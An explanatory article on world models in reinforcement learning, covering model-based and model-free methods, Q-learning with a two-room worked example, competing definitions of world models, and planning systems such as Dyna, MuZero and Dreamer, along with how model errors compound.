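# World models in reinforcement learning and whether a model-free agent needs one

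## What do "model-based" and "model-free" mean, and when does an agent have a world model?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent is any system that takes in information and picks actions, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller. When the agent acts, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward, which measures how good the immediate result was. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so it has to find out by acting. Because an action can lead to reward long after the agent takes it, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

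*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines a model-based learner as one that learns a model and uses it to derive a controller, and a model-free learner as one that learns a controller without learning a model. A model predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and a controller is a rule for acting. A model-free agent learns from its rewards which actions tend to turn out well. Researchers at the time disagreed about which approach was better.

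In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently without building any representation of it. Model-free agents that cope with a wide range of tasks seem to support his view. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that such agents end up with a model of the world even though nobody built one into them. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "having a world model" means, and people use the phrase in quite different ways.

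### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of the theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- States. A state, s, describes the environment at one moment, in enough detail to settle the odds of what comes next.
- Actions. An action, a, is one of the things the agent can do.
- The transition function, P(s′|s,a). This gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
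- The reward function, R(s,a,s′). This gives the number the agent receives when action a takes it from s to s′.
- The discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state. The basic theory also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time and that the agent sees the state exactly. In practice, the agent often cannot see the state exactly (a robot's camera does not show what is behind the door), which is called partial observability.

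An agent's policy, π, is its rule for acting. In the simplest case, a policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more generally, as taking in the task and the whole history of observations and actions. If the environment is familiar and fully visible, the policy can use the current state in place of the history. In an unfamiliar environment, the history is useful even when nothing is hidden, because past transitions give information about how that environment works.

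The agent wants a high return, which is the sum of its rewards from now on, each one discounted by how far off it is:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be seen as an interest rate, as the agent's chance of surviving another step, or just as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

A Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Q-values obey a useful rule. The return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent lands, so the Q-value of one action depends on the Q-values of the actions available one step later. This is the Bellman equation, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state in essentially this form:

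Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · [ R(s,a,s′) + γ · Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) · Q(s′,a′) ]

The outer sum runs over every possible next state s′ and weights each by its probability. The inner sum runs over the actions a′ that the policy might take there, weighted by how likely the policy is to take them. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the inner sum gives way to the single best action:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · [ R(s,a,s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

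Once an agent has these optimal Q-values it needs nothing else in order to act well. It takes the action with the highest one.

### Two rooms

A small example shows the difference between the two approaches. An agent starts each episode in the same state and can go left or right. Going left leads to room A with probability 0.8 and room B with probability 0.2, and going right reverses these probabilities. Entering A gives a reward of 10, and entering B gives a reward of 4. The episode then ends, and the agent returns to the start to begin another. Because every episode is short, discounting is unnecessary, so γ = 1.

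Since nothing happens after the agent enters a room, the Q-values that follow are zero and the Bellman equation shrinks to a weighted average:

Q(left) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

Q(right) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2

The agent should go left. Anyone who knows the transition function and the rewards can calculate this before the agent takes a step. In problems with many steps and states, the calculation is much longer, and planning algorithms are ways of organising it.

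To see how the recursion works, suppose a corridor leads to the start state, and its only action, "walk on", gives no reward. If the agent will choose the better action at the end of the corridor, the Q-value of "walk on" is 0 + max(8.8, 5.2) = 8.8. If the agent will toss a coin there, the Q-value is the average of 8.8 and 5.2, which is 7. So a Q-value is always relative to some way of behaving afterwards.

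### Learning the same numbers without the odds

Now suppose the agent has no idea of the probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets to the same Q-values from experience. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

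The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. The part r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, based on the reward the agent actually received and its current estimate of the value of the state it reached. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes.

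Say the table starts at zero and α is 0.1. The agent goes left, happens to land in A and receives 10. The update is

Q(left) ← 0 + 0.1 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 1

One trip has moved the estimate from 0 to 1. If the next trip left ends in B, the estimate moves to 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3. A trip pays 10 if it ends in A and 4 if it ends in B. Trips to A are four times as common, so the average change per trip is 0.1 × (8.8 − Q), where Q is the current estimate. The estimate therefore rises on average while it is below 8.8, and after fifty trips left it averages about 8.75. At 8.8 the average change is zero, because a trip to A raises the estimate by 0.12 and a trip to B, which is a quarter as common, lowers it by 0.48.

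The 0.8 appears in the Bellman equation but not in the Q-learning update. The Bellman equation averages over all possible next states, which requires their probabilities. Q-learning uses only the next state that occurred. Because the environment draws that state with the right probability, updates over many trips approximate the same average, and the agent learns a value that depends on the probabilities without estimating them.

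With a fixed α, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 8.8. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, how the agent behaves while gathering data doesn't affect the values the estimates converge to.

### What the label "model-free" applies to

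Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, which Q-learning lacks. A chess player thinking through a line of play can go back and try another from the same position, but an agent acting in the real world can't undo a move and must carry on from wherever it ends up. A model lets an agent predict what would happen after any action in any state, in any order and as often as it likes.

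An agent can learn its model, or its designers can supply it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and shogi by playing against itself, was given the rules of each game, and Moerland and colleagues class it as model-based with a known model. They also require a model-based method to learn a policy or value function that covers all states, which excludes a system that learns a model but plans afresh from each position and stores nothing. Under a broader definition that is simpler to apply, a method is model-based if it learns or receives an explicit model, meaning a separate part designed to predict the environment, and uses that model to choose actions or train the policy. A method without such a part is model-free.

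Even so, the line between model-based and model-free methods is not sharp. Many model-free methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the agent reuses to learn more from each one. If the buffer in the two-room example holds ten trips left, and eight of them ended in A, dividing eight by ten gives an estimate of P(A|left). The simplest explicit models estimate probabilities in the same way. Moerland and colleagues accordingly regard the buffer as a kind of table of transitions and call the line between the two kinds of method thin. Deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning that DeepMind trained on Atari games, keep such a buffer, but researchers still call them model-free.

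"Model-free" describes a training method. A worse confusion comes from applying the label to the agent that the method produces, or to the neural network usually inside that agent, because the three can differ in whether they involve a model. To check whether a method is model-free, one reads the training code and looks for a component that predicts the environment.

The finished agent is a rule that turns inputs into actions. Suppose two programs solve the two-room problem. One calculates 8.8 and 5.2 from the transition function, and the other runs Q-learning for a few hundred trips. Both then write down "go left" and delete everything else. The finished agents are identical, so no test of them can show which one came from a model-based method. Some model-based methods likewise use their model only to give a policy practice, and the policy then runs without it.

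An agent's network can compute the same rule in many different ways. A pocket calculator and a printed multiplication table agree on every product they both cover, but only the calculator multiplies. Q-learning adjusts a network to make its estimates accurate, without restricting how the network computes them. If the easiest way for a large network to get good Q-values is to keep track of where things are and work out what will happen next, the update rule allows it. The result is usually called an implicit model, meaning information about the transition function that an observer can recover from the agent's policy, values or activations, although the designers built no part to hold it.

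### Four things that people call a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, remark that when a model is explicit, it is clear where it is and how it got there. Whether an agent has an implicit model depends on the definition, and the literature does not agree on one. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, contrast a narrow usage in model-based reinforcement learning, where a world model is a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, with a wider one that includes general-purpose simulators able to support causal and counterfactual reasoning. They trace the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Zhu's definition is wider still and includes any learned representation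 that captures some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. That definition suits an introduction to a broad field, but it is too loose for deciding whether model-free agents have world models, since almost any network that does its job would meet it.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation P̂(s′|s,a) of the true transition function whose error never exceeds some bound ε. If an agent's approximation puts the chance of reaching A by going left at 0.75, for example, it is off by 0.05. The smaller ε is, the stricter the definition, and with ε = 1 any guess would pass. The definition leaves out rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues include the reward function in "the model", and Moerland and colleagues agree that strictly speaking it belongs there, but they set it aside because a single number is usually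 easy to predict. Leaving it out also helps separate what the agent has learned about the world from what it has learned about what is rewarded.

Even with that definition in hand, a claim that some agent "has a world model" could mean any of four things.

#### A built component that predicts

The agent contains a component designed to predict next states. The evidence is the design itself, plus a test of the component's predictions on transitions that were not in its training data. In the two-room case, its prediction for "left" should be close to 0.8. Passing the test shows that good predictions are available inside the agent, but not that they affect its actions, since a designer can attach an excellent predictor to a policy that doesn't use it.

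#### A decodable state

Here the claim is that an observer can read the state of the world from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple function trained to predict some fact about the world from the activations alone.

Li and colleagues turn this practice into a strict definition. Let W be the world, X the network's input, and "obs" the process, such as a camera, that produces the input from the world. The network turns X into an output Y in two stages, and Z stands for the activations in between, which the first stage, f₁, computes. The network contains a world model M if M is a simple summary of the world and a simple function g can read that summary off Z. In symbols, for every state w of the world,

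φ(w) = g( f₁( obs(w) ) )

where φ is the function that summarises the world directly. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the real living room, with all its clutter, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. If the definition holds, a person who looks at the room and marks the plan will agree with a person who sees only the network's activations and applies g to them.

Both φ and g have to be simple (g is often linear, a weighted sum of activations). With no limit on g, a researcher could pick a function complex enough to do all the computation itself, and its success would be little evidence about the network. Some trivial cases still meet the simplicity requirement, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

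The model should be *learned*, which means that no equally simple function could have read M directly from the input. Suppose an agent navigates two rooms by camera, and room A has red walls and room B blue ones. A probe will easily find "in A" or "in B" in the activations, but a weighted sum of the raw pixels would have found it too, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network learned the distinction. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Counts of which words occur near which others, for instance, already contain a rough linear map of some facts about geography and society, so finding such a map inside a network that received those counts proves little. Similarly, a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that one can typically reconstruct the shape of a smoothly evolving physical system's whole behaviour from a long enough run of single-number readings, without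 a neural network.

The model should also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function can compute M from the network's output. If the network's task is to name the room it is in, we would expect its activations to encode the room, so a model of the room would not be emergent.

It should also be *causal*, meaning that what the network does should depend on M. The standard example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when they held that neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero. Without such a test, a probe may pick up information that the network never uses, because with enough activations to choose from, some weighted sum will match some simple fact about the world.

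Experimenters can test these conditions, and a finding that meets all of them shows much more than a correlation. But it is still a finding about states, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. An agent's activations may reveal that it is in room B without encoding that going right usually leads there. Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model requires the transition function, so by that definition decoding the state gives only one ingredient of a world model.

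#### Recoverable dynamics

On this reading, an agent has a world model if someone can work out the transition function from its policy or Q-values. Showing this requires a procedure for doing so and a proof or test that its results are close to the true function. Richens and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for agents that are good enough at a wide range of goals.

In the two-room example, the Q-learner never estimated a probability, but an observer who knows the rewards can calculate the whole transition function from its finished table, without ever visiting the environment. The table lists 8.8 for left and 5.2 for right, and the reward is 10 in A and 4 in B. If p is the probability that left leads to A, then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 8.8, so p = 0.8. The same calculation for right gives 0.2.

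With any such procedure, it matters how much of the answer the researcher supplied. This one needed the two payments and the fact that there are only two rooms. With a third room, there would be two unknown probabilities for each action and still only one equation. Richens and colleagues raise a related concern about probes. A researcher has to train a probe on examples of the right answer, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each. Their own procedure takes only the policy as input, so it gives better evidence about where the model is.

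#### Predictions that the agent uses to plan

The strongest claim is that the agent chooses its actions by predicting what each alternative would lead to and comparing the results. Neither good performance nor a recoverable world model is evidence for this, because a Q-learner can have both and still choose its actions by looking up stored values in a table.

That table is a complete agent. It consists of the numbers 8.8 and 5.2 and an instruction to take the action with the larger one. As shown above, an observer who knows how the numbers were produced can work backwards from them to the exact transition function. But when the agent acts, it only compares the two numbers and goes left. No step of the computation represents room A or room B, or computes where "left" leads. So recoverable dynamics do not imply planning. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they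 do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

The implication can also fail in the other direction. An agent might plan carefully with a bad model, or plan badly with a good one, and in either case an observer could infer the wrong transition function from its choices.

Showing that an agent plans requires examining its computation. A researcher would need to find activations that represent outcomes that have not happened yet ("if left, then probably A"), change them, and watch the behaviour. If the researcher overwrites the prediction so that left now seems to lead to B and right to A, an agent that plans to reach A should go right. The two-number table has nothing to overwrite except the values themselves. Richens and colleagues object that such tests risk being circular, because an agent that adapts sensibly to changes in its internal model must already have had a causal model. This objection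 is strong if the researcher assumes in advance that the agent will adapt sensibly, but it seems weaker if the researcher makes the change without knowing what the agent will do and would have accepted a failure as evidence that it has no model.

Li and colleagues would not call the table a world model. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves so far, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, treat a policy as containing a world model whenever the policy determines one. The two groups need not disagree about any fact, because Li and colleagues ask how a system works inside, while Richens and colleagues ask what information it must carry. The second question is the one that bears on how hard an agent is to train, since a learner cannot end up with information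 it had no way to acquire. The first matters more for predicting what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, where a stored answer may be missing but a working model would still produce one.

### Why acting "as if" it had beliefs is not enough

An older and quicker argument that every sensible agent has a world model comes from decision theory. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved what is now the best-known representation theorem. It assumes that an agent's preferences among all the acts open to it satisfy certain axioms of rationality, such as that an agent which prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. If the axioms hold, there is a set of probabilities and a scale of utilities such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The agent behaves *as if* the probabilities were its beliefs and the utilities measured what it wanted.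 If beliefs about what each action leads to count as a world model, then being rational appears to be enough for an agent to have one.

Savage's axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, and they don't involve the true transition function. Suppose an agent in the two-room building has perfectly consistent preferences but acts as if left led to A with probability 0.3 and right led to A with probability 0.6. It then values left at 5.8 and right at 7.6, so it always goes right and collects an average of 5.2 when it could have had 8.8. Savage's theorem still applies to this agent and assigns it the probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. Those probabilities correctly describe the agent's outlook but not the building, and nothing in the theorem could have revealed the error.

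Richens and colleagues develop this point with an agent that picks its actions at random. An interpreter can find beliefs that fit this agent too. If it believed that left and right each led to A half the time, it would value both at 7, and choosing at random would be as good as any other policy. But choosing at random requires no knowledge of the building, so it would be odd to conclude from the fit that the agent had learned something about it.

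Savage's theorem also requires the agent's ranking of all the acts, including those it would never choose, but the agent's policy shows only which act it ranks first. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem's rationality assumptions are strong and that most current AI systems do not satisfy them.

The axioms do not tie the agent's choices to the real environment. The misinformed agent is fully consistent but does not do well. Success can provide the missing tie, so Richens and colleagues drop the axioms and assume competence instead. They assume that the agent's chance of achieving each goal in the actual environment falls short of the best possible chance by no more than a fixed fraction, the failure rate δ. They also consider measuring the agent's success by its own model of the world. The same proof then holds, and the same procedure returns the agent's subjective model, whether or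 not that model is true.

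## How does an agent learn a model and plan with it?

An agent can learn a model of the two-room building by counting past transitions. In larger environments almost no state occurs twice, so researchers train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each transition the agent experiences is a training example, with the observed next state as the target.

*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using the model. In background planning, the model generates practice data for the policy. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to look ahead before each action. Only decision-time planning is planning in the strict sense, since after background planning the policy can run without the model.

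### Dyna: extra practice from a model

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990) is a small extension of Q-learning. After each real step, the agent updates its Q-table as usual and records the transition in its model. It then makes k more updates with the same rule, using next states and rewards from the model. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton calls these updates learning when the experience is real and planning when it is hypothetical.

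In the two-room example, the agent had gone left twice, reaching A once and B once, and Q(left) stood at 1.3 with a learning rate of 0.1. From those two trips the model puts P(A|left) at 0.5. Suppose k is 3 and the simulated trips happen to end in A, B and A:

Q(left) ← 1.3 + 0.1 × (10 − 1.3) = 2.17

Q(left) ← 2.17 + 0.1 × (4 − 2.17) ≈ 2.35

Q(left) ← 2.35 + 0.1 × (10 − 2.35) ≈ 3.12

The estimate has more than doubled without the agent moving. But the simulated trips pull the estimate towards 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while the true value is 8.8. A thousand more simulated trips would leave it fluctuating around 7. Simulation gets more out of the data the agent already has, but it can't correct a misleading sample.

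The gain is larger when reward lies many steps away. Sutton's test was a maze on a 6 by 9 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing anywhere else. Without simulated steps, each trip taught the agent only one more step of the route, working backwards from the goal. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the agent had a policy for much of the maze halfway through its second trip, and by the fourth it was generally taking the shortest path. (This agent stored a policy and state values separately; Sutton called the Q-learning version Dyna-Q.)

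A replay buffer can also pass value estimates back to earlier states by reusing stored transitions. Dedieu and colleagues cite earlier findings that Dyna with one-step simulations does no better than model-free learning with replay. Unlike replay, a model that runs for several steps can continue from a stored state with actions the agent never tried there.

Dyna does all this work in the background. In Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), execution is fully reactive, meaning the agent does not plan between perceiving and acting. To choose an action, it reads its table, as a Q-learner does.

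### MuZero: searching with a learned model

Dyna's maze has few enough squares for the model to be a table. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, most of which have no bearing on the score. MuZero, the DeepMind program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, avoids predicting them. It has three functions, which neural networks compute:

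- Representation, h, turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- Dynamics, g, takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- Prediction, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The superscripts count imagined steps, so s³ is the hidden state three imagined actions from now.

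Before each move MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from s⁰ and its branches are actions. Each simulation walks down from the top, and at every hidden state s it takes the action a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of trying a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(s,a) is the probability the network's policy gives a. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried a, N(s) is the total over all actions at that state, and c is about 1.25. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. Suppose two actions each have P = 0.5. The search has tried the first three times, with an average result of 0.8. It has never tried the second, whose Q is still 0. The first scores 0.8 + 0.27 = 1.07 and the second 0 + 1.08 = 1.08, so the search now tries the second.

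When the walk reaches an action it has not tried from that state, g computes the new hidden state and reward, and f estimates the value of that new state. The program then uses the result to update the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, it picks a real move, favouring those the search visited most.

For training, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and runs the model forward five steps, using the actions that it actually took in that game. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

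- The reward target is the reward that the agent received.
- The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the discounted reward over the next several steps, plus the search's estimate of the value after them.
- The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

The loss is the sum of the three errors over all the steps, plus a penalty on large network weights. The policy helps to guide the search and then learns to imitate it, so the next search starts from better guesses.

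None of these targets is an observation, and nothing in training requires MuZero to reconstruct the screen from its hidden state or to match that state to the true state of the environment. In the two-room problem, the deterministic dynamics function could map "left" to a single hidden state with a reward of 8.8. That state would correspond to no real room, but the prediction would be as good as the targets require, because 8.8 is the average reward for going left. MuZero's model therefore only has to match the environment's values and rewards, a relation called value equivalence. It need not simulate what the agent sees, or even be a world model in the sense of an approximation to P(s′|s,a).

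Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero planned well enough with its learned model to match AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero had the rules. MuZero received a list of legal moves only for the current board position. Deeper in the search tree, it could try illegal moves, but the network soon learned to give them almost no probability because they never occurred in its games.

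### Dreamer: training a policy in imagination

The Dreamer family goes back to background planning, with neural networks in place of Dyna's tables. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its model has six parts:

- A sequence model keeps a running memory, h, which it updates from the previous memory, representation and action.
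- An encoder turns the current input, together with the memory, into a compact representation, z.
- A dynamics predictor guesses z from the memory alone, without seeing the input.
- A reward predictor estimates the reward from h and z.
- A continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on.
- A decoder reconstructs the input from h and z.

The dynamics predictor makes imagination possible. When there is no real input to encode, the model uses the predictor's output in place of the encoder's, and it can continue the sequence for as long as it is given actions.

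Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, is high when the model gave low probability to the actual input, reward or continuation. The other two losses both measure the gap between the encoder's representation and the dynamics predictor's prediction of it. L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor to match the representation, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce representations that are easier to predict. If L_rep were too strong, the encoder could learn to give the same output for every image, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, L_rep has a small weight, and neither loss affects training once the gap falls below a fixed threshold.

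Two further networks learn how to behave: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. Starting from a state the agent encountered in the environment, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next representation and reward, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the return from later steps. Training makes the actor's choices more likely if the imagined trajectory's return is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it is lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

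The decoder ensures that the representations carry information about the input. It isn't used to produce imagined trajectories, because these consist of representations. In the real environment, the actor samples an action without lookahead. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned the same game from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing it during training. Training had three phases. In the first, one network learned to compress video frames into short codes, and a second, a transformer, learned to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions by restoring codes that had been corrupted with noise, a technique borrowed from image generators. In the second phase, the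 researchers added action outputs, trained to copy the human players, and reward outputs, trained to recognise success at each of 20 tasks. In the third, the policy practised inside the frozen model. Each update depended on whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than expected, but not by how much, and included a penalty for straying far from the policy copied from the human players.

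The researchers then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, and no earlier agent had found one after training only on recorded data.

In a more direct test of the model, a person played inside it and tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The earlier model tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks, which suggests it had learned what Minecraft videos look like without learning what placing a block does. But Dreamer 4's model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

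Hafner and colleagues also tested how much action data the model needs. They supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. The model kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. So it can learn most of what it needs from video without actions, although a transition function requires some data on what each action does.

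In July 2026 a small team released OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 with full training code, as Noqta (2026) reports. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) modifies Dreamer by dropping the decoder and training the model to predict its own internal representations. Zenke Lab's announcement *New paper* (2026) explains that reconstructing images can make an agent attend to visual detail that is irrelevant to the task. The change brings Dreamer closer to MuZero, though earlier attempts to drop reconstruction had done worse on hard benchmarks. In robotics, The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video and stays stable for over a minute at 10 frames a second.

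### How errors add up

Over a minute at that speed, a model makes about 600 predictions in a row, each using earlier predictions as input. If the model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Over 600 steps, the chance is about 0.002.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide. Some errors are harmless (a cloud of the wrong shape) and others fade. But some grow, because a slightly wrong prediction gives the model an input unlike any in its training data, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. To limit this, Dreamer 4's designers add a little noise to the past frames that the model receives, so that it learns to tolerate imperfect input. They also train it to output the clean frame directly. Similar video models output a correction to a noisy frame, but the designers found that small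 errors in these corrections built up over long videos.

A model can therefore make only small errors at each step and still not produce a useful simulation. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines separate levels of capability for predicting one step and for simulating many steps well enough to support decisions.

The simulation lemma puts a limit on the damage. It goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh and has several versions with different constants, one of which follows quickly from the Bellman equation. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that the model has them right. Then for any policy and any starting state s,

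|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε · R_max / (1 − γ)²

where V(s) is the expected return in the real environment and V̂(s) is the expected return in the model.

The first factor of 1 / (1 − γ) appears because no return can exceed R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max / (1 − γ). Shifting a probability of ε from the best possible future to the worst therefore changes the expected return by at most ε · R_max / (1 − γ). The second factor appears because the model can make such an error at every step. Later errors are discounted, so the bound for one error is multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

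With ε = 0.01, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The largest possible return is 10, so the model's estimate is off by at most a tenth of that. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, and the largest possible return is also 100, so the lemma guarantees nothing. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997. To guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the largest possible return, ε would have to be at most 0.0003.

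If the agent adopts the policy that looks best in the model, it can lose up to twice the bound compared with the best policy, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. In practice the loss is usually much smaller, because few model errors replace the best possible future with the worst. A more serious problem is that the error limit ε has to hold for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. A network that predicts well on its training data may be badly wrong elsewhere.

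### How a planner exploits a model's errors

Planning makes such mistakes more harmful, because a planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose there are 100 plans, each worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will look worth about 7.5 on average but deliver 5, and this gap grows as the planner compares more plans. Even if some plans are worth 6, the planner will often choose a plan worth 5 that the model has greatly overrated.

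The same thing happens when a policy trains inside a model. Training reinforces any behaviour for which the model predicts too much reward, so the policy moves towards situations where the model is wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses, and that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

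MuZero's results fit this account, though they do not prove it. In Go, where its model was very accurate, it kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed this to a less accurate model.

Acting in the real environment corrects some of a model's errors but not others. In one experiment, Sutton let a Dyna-Q agent learn a short route through a maze, then blocked that route and opened a longer one. The model still showed the old route as clear, so the agent tried it, failed and updated the model. It reliably found the new route after about 800 steps. In another experiment, he opened a shortcut and left the old route in place. The model still showed a wall where the shortcut was, so the agent had no reason to try it,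 and the ordinary version never found it. A version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time did find the shortcut, but it occasionally wasted moves.

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't check its model in this way, so Dreamer 4 includes other precautions. Half of the training data shows players succeeding at a task. A model that learned its dynamics from those clips would predict success too often, so Dreamer 4 learns its dynamics only from a uniform sample of the recordings. Its predictions of future frames also can't depend on which task the agent is attempting. Otherwise the model could learn that an agent trying to find a diamond tends to find one, whatever it does. The penalty for straying from human play also helps, because it keeps the policy near situations that the data cover.

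Short rollouts are the most common remedy. At 99% accuracy per step, a 16-step rollout has an 85% chance of containing no errors. But the critic must then estimate the return beyond the horizon, and it makes errors too. Dedieu and colleagues keep imagined rollouts much shorter than real ones and don't train on them until the model has seen enough real data. In a survival game similar to Minecraft, their agent earned 67% of the maximum reward with this delay and 34% without it.

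A designer can also train an ensemble of models, each with different initial random weights or a different sample of the data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. Suppose five models score one plan 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9, and another 15, 3, 8, 2 and 12. A planner using only the first model would choose the second plan. A planner that averages all five scores would choose the first plan, by 8.8 to 8, and it could also subtract a penalty for disagreement. Averaging and penalizing disagreement both fail if all the models make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they learn from similar data.

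Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors. In model-predictive control, the agent uses its model to find a good sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again from there. One way to find the sequence is to generate many at random, keep those with the best predicted results, generate new ones similar to them, and repeat. Each new observation removes the accumulated prediction error, but the agent has to search again at every step. Replanning does not make long plans reliable, because the first action may be good only if the fiftieth prediction is right. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two models. One proposes a chain of states, each close to the one before, that leads to the goal, and the other finds the actions that get from each state to the next. On navigation and manipulation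 tasks, this improved performance by 135% over model-predictive control with a single model.

Designers can also keep retraining the model as the policy changes. World-VLA-Loop, a robotics system, adds the updated policy's behaviour to the model's training data, so that the model improves in the states the policy now visits. Some models are too inaccurate for optimising a policy inside them. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which uses world models to help robots keep old skills while learning new ones, reports this problem with one of its models and uses that model only for fixed-length rehearsals.

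## Does learning a model make agents perform better?

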